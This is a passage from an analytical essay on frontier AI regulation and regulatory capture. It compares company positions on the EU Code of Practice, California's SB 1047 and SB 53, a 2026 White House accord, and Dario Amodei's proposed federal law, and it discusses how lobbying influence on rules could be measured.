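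Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the Code was designed with AI stakeholders and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP. But European industry generally said that the Act and the Code went too far, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

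Lobbying seems to have weakened the safety chapter less than the copyright rules. Someone at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but far less strongly than the copyright measures. The final Code also includes the fixed reporting deadlines that the Act lacks. Companies may have fought hardest against rules that threatened the way they had already built their models.

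### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. SB 53, which passed a year later, mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks and report certain incidents.

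The main developers took these positions:

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Did not endorse it, and asked California to accept compliance with the EU Code or federal agreements instead |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; trade groups it belongs to lobbied against it |
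| Meta | Opposed it, partly over the effect on openly released models | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it |

Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported SB 1047. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it, though many of their employers opposed it.

Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is unusually easy to trace because its letters were public. In July 2024 it asked lawmakers to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers made both changes in August. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had accepted reasonable suggestions from Anthropic and others. Anthropic had reasonably argued that officials could easily get detailed safety rules wrong while the science was so young. But the amendments also made it harder for the state to act before a disaster, which was much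 of the bill's purpose.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how risky their uses were. Company lobbying may have influenced him, but people with no stake in the industry could share his stated objection.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to their draft report. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them, a much better balance than in the European workshops. The final report summarised the feedback without naming who said what, so outsiders can compare a company's request with the report's changes only if the company published its response.

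SB 53 drew on that report, but lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. They narrowed whistleblower protection, cut the maximum fine and removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. The timing of these changes doesn't show who asked for them.

The remaining requirements were close to what the leading labs were already doing, as Anthropic acknowledged when it endorsed the bill. One former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, since this costs them little and forces competitors to match them. SB 53 doesn't fit that pattern very well, because its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its bigger weakness is that each developer writes its own framework. Still, making a voluntary promise binding is useful because a company under commercial pressure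 can no longer quietly drop it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At the launch, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

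The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the chairs of the White House task force and company leaders agreed deadlines for four of its main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing that date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards.

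This order is odd because an auditor hired in December may have no agreed minimum standard for a month. The companies also hire the auditors, much as Boeing selected and paid the people who certified its aircraft. Both the companies and the auditors could therefore benefit from lenient audits unless the January standards set rules for independence.

The Accord's advantages are that it was quick and that it includes Meta, which refused to sign the European Code. It does not include Microsoft or Amazon, both major cloud providers. A federal agency making a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, then invite and consider public comments. The administration could skip these steps because the Accord is voluntary, so groups outside the negotiations had no formal opportunity to object.

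### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors
- measures to slow the development of the most capable models

The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

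David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former "AI czar", called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. In October, he had argued in more detail against a bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

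A rough calculation supports part of his objection. At the chip speed used earlier for cloud providers, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, that costs about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Having to pay for evaluators and risk assessments as well would be a much heavier burden for the start-up than for Anthropic.

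But the lower threshold is also justified because it would cover models that California's higher one would miss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, so California's threshold would exempt many of them. A company trying only to burden its rivals would have little reason to give up that exemption. Lawmakers could keep the lower threshold and spare start-ups by adding a revenue test like California's.

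The best argument for Amodei's position is that a careful company will lose customers to its competitors unless they follow the same rules. Amodei believes competition can also spread good practices, for example when recruits choose the more responsible employer, but his request for a law suggests he doesn't think this is enough. Anthropic has also made some concessions in advance, giving METR's evaluators access and delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay may be a smaller concession than it sounds, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

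In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long advocated regulation despite being accused of regulatory capture for it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) is too sweeping when it says that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already backed his September call to slow down.

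Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, rather than on advance approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European liability rules start to apply on 9 December 2026. Liability would let companies choose their own safety methods, without giving incumbents a say in what others choose. But it works badly when victims don't know that an AI system harmed them or can't get the logs to prove it, and no payment could make up for a catastrophe. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can themselves serve a commercial interest. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups benefit from lighter rules.

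Other critics want stricter rules than Amodei does. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, agrees that AI needs regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He may be right, but a company that sells AI models was always unlikely to propose a pause. If Congress starts from Anthropic's five principles, it could end up debating how fast labs should develop AI without seriously considering a pause.

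### Comparing what companies asked for with what they got

One way to look for regulatory capture is to compare companies' requests with the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) does this for the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal by the European Commission to loosen data protection and AI rules. The industry group DigitalEurope had asked the EU to clarify that data with names replaced by codes is not personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. The Commission proposed something very similar, but it could have got the idea from the EU's highest court, which had ruled along similar lines two months earlier.

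In another of the report's examples, the Commission's proposal matches Google's request less closely. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse when someone abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. Either change would weaken people's rights. The report also concentrates on cases where industry got roughly what it wanted. To measure influence, researchers would also need to count the requests that failed.

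Studies of US federal rulemaking give mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite research finding that well-resourced businesses have disproportionate influence on the rules. They also cite large computer analyses that find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the rules contain. One study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a company's comment mainly to help the rule survive a court challenge.

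A better study would record every request from every side, whether the text changed afterwards, and what reason the drafters gave. Suppose companies got 20 of their 40 requests, while civil society groups got 8 of 40. The gap would be a reason to look closer, but the companies might have asked for smaller changes or made better arguments. Researchers would then have to check whether independent engineers agreed that the original rule was unworkable, and whether the drafters found another way to provide the same protection or gave it up.

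The audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53 is a good candidate for this kind of check. Developers would have had more than four years to prepare. In December 2026 six companies agreed to hire outside auditors within four weeks, so it is hard to believe that the original deadline was impractical.
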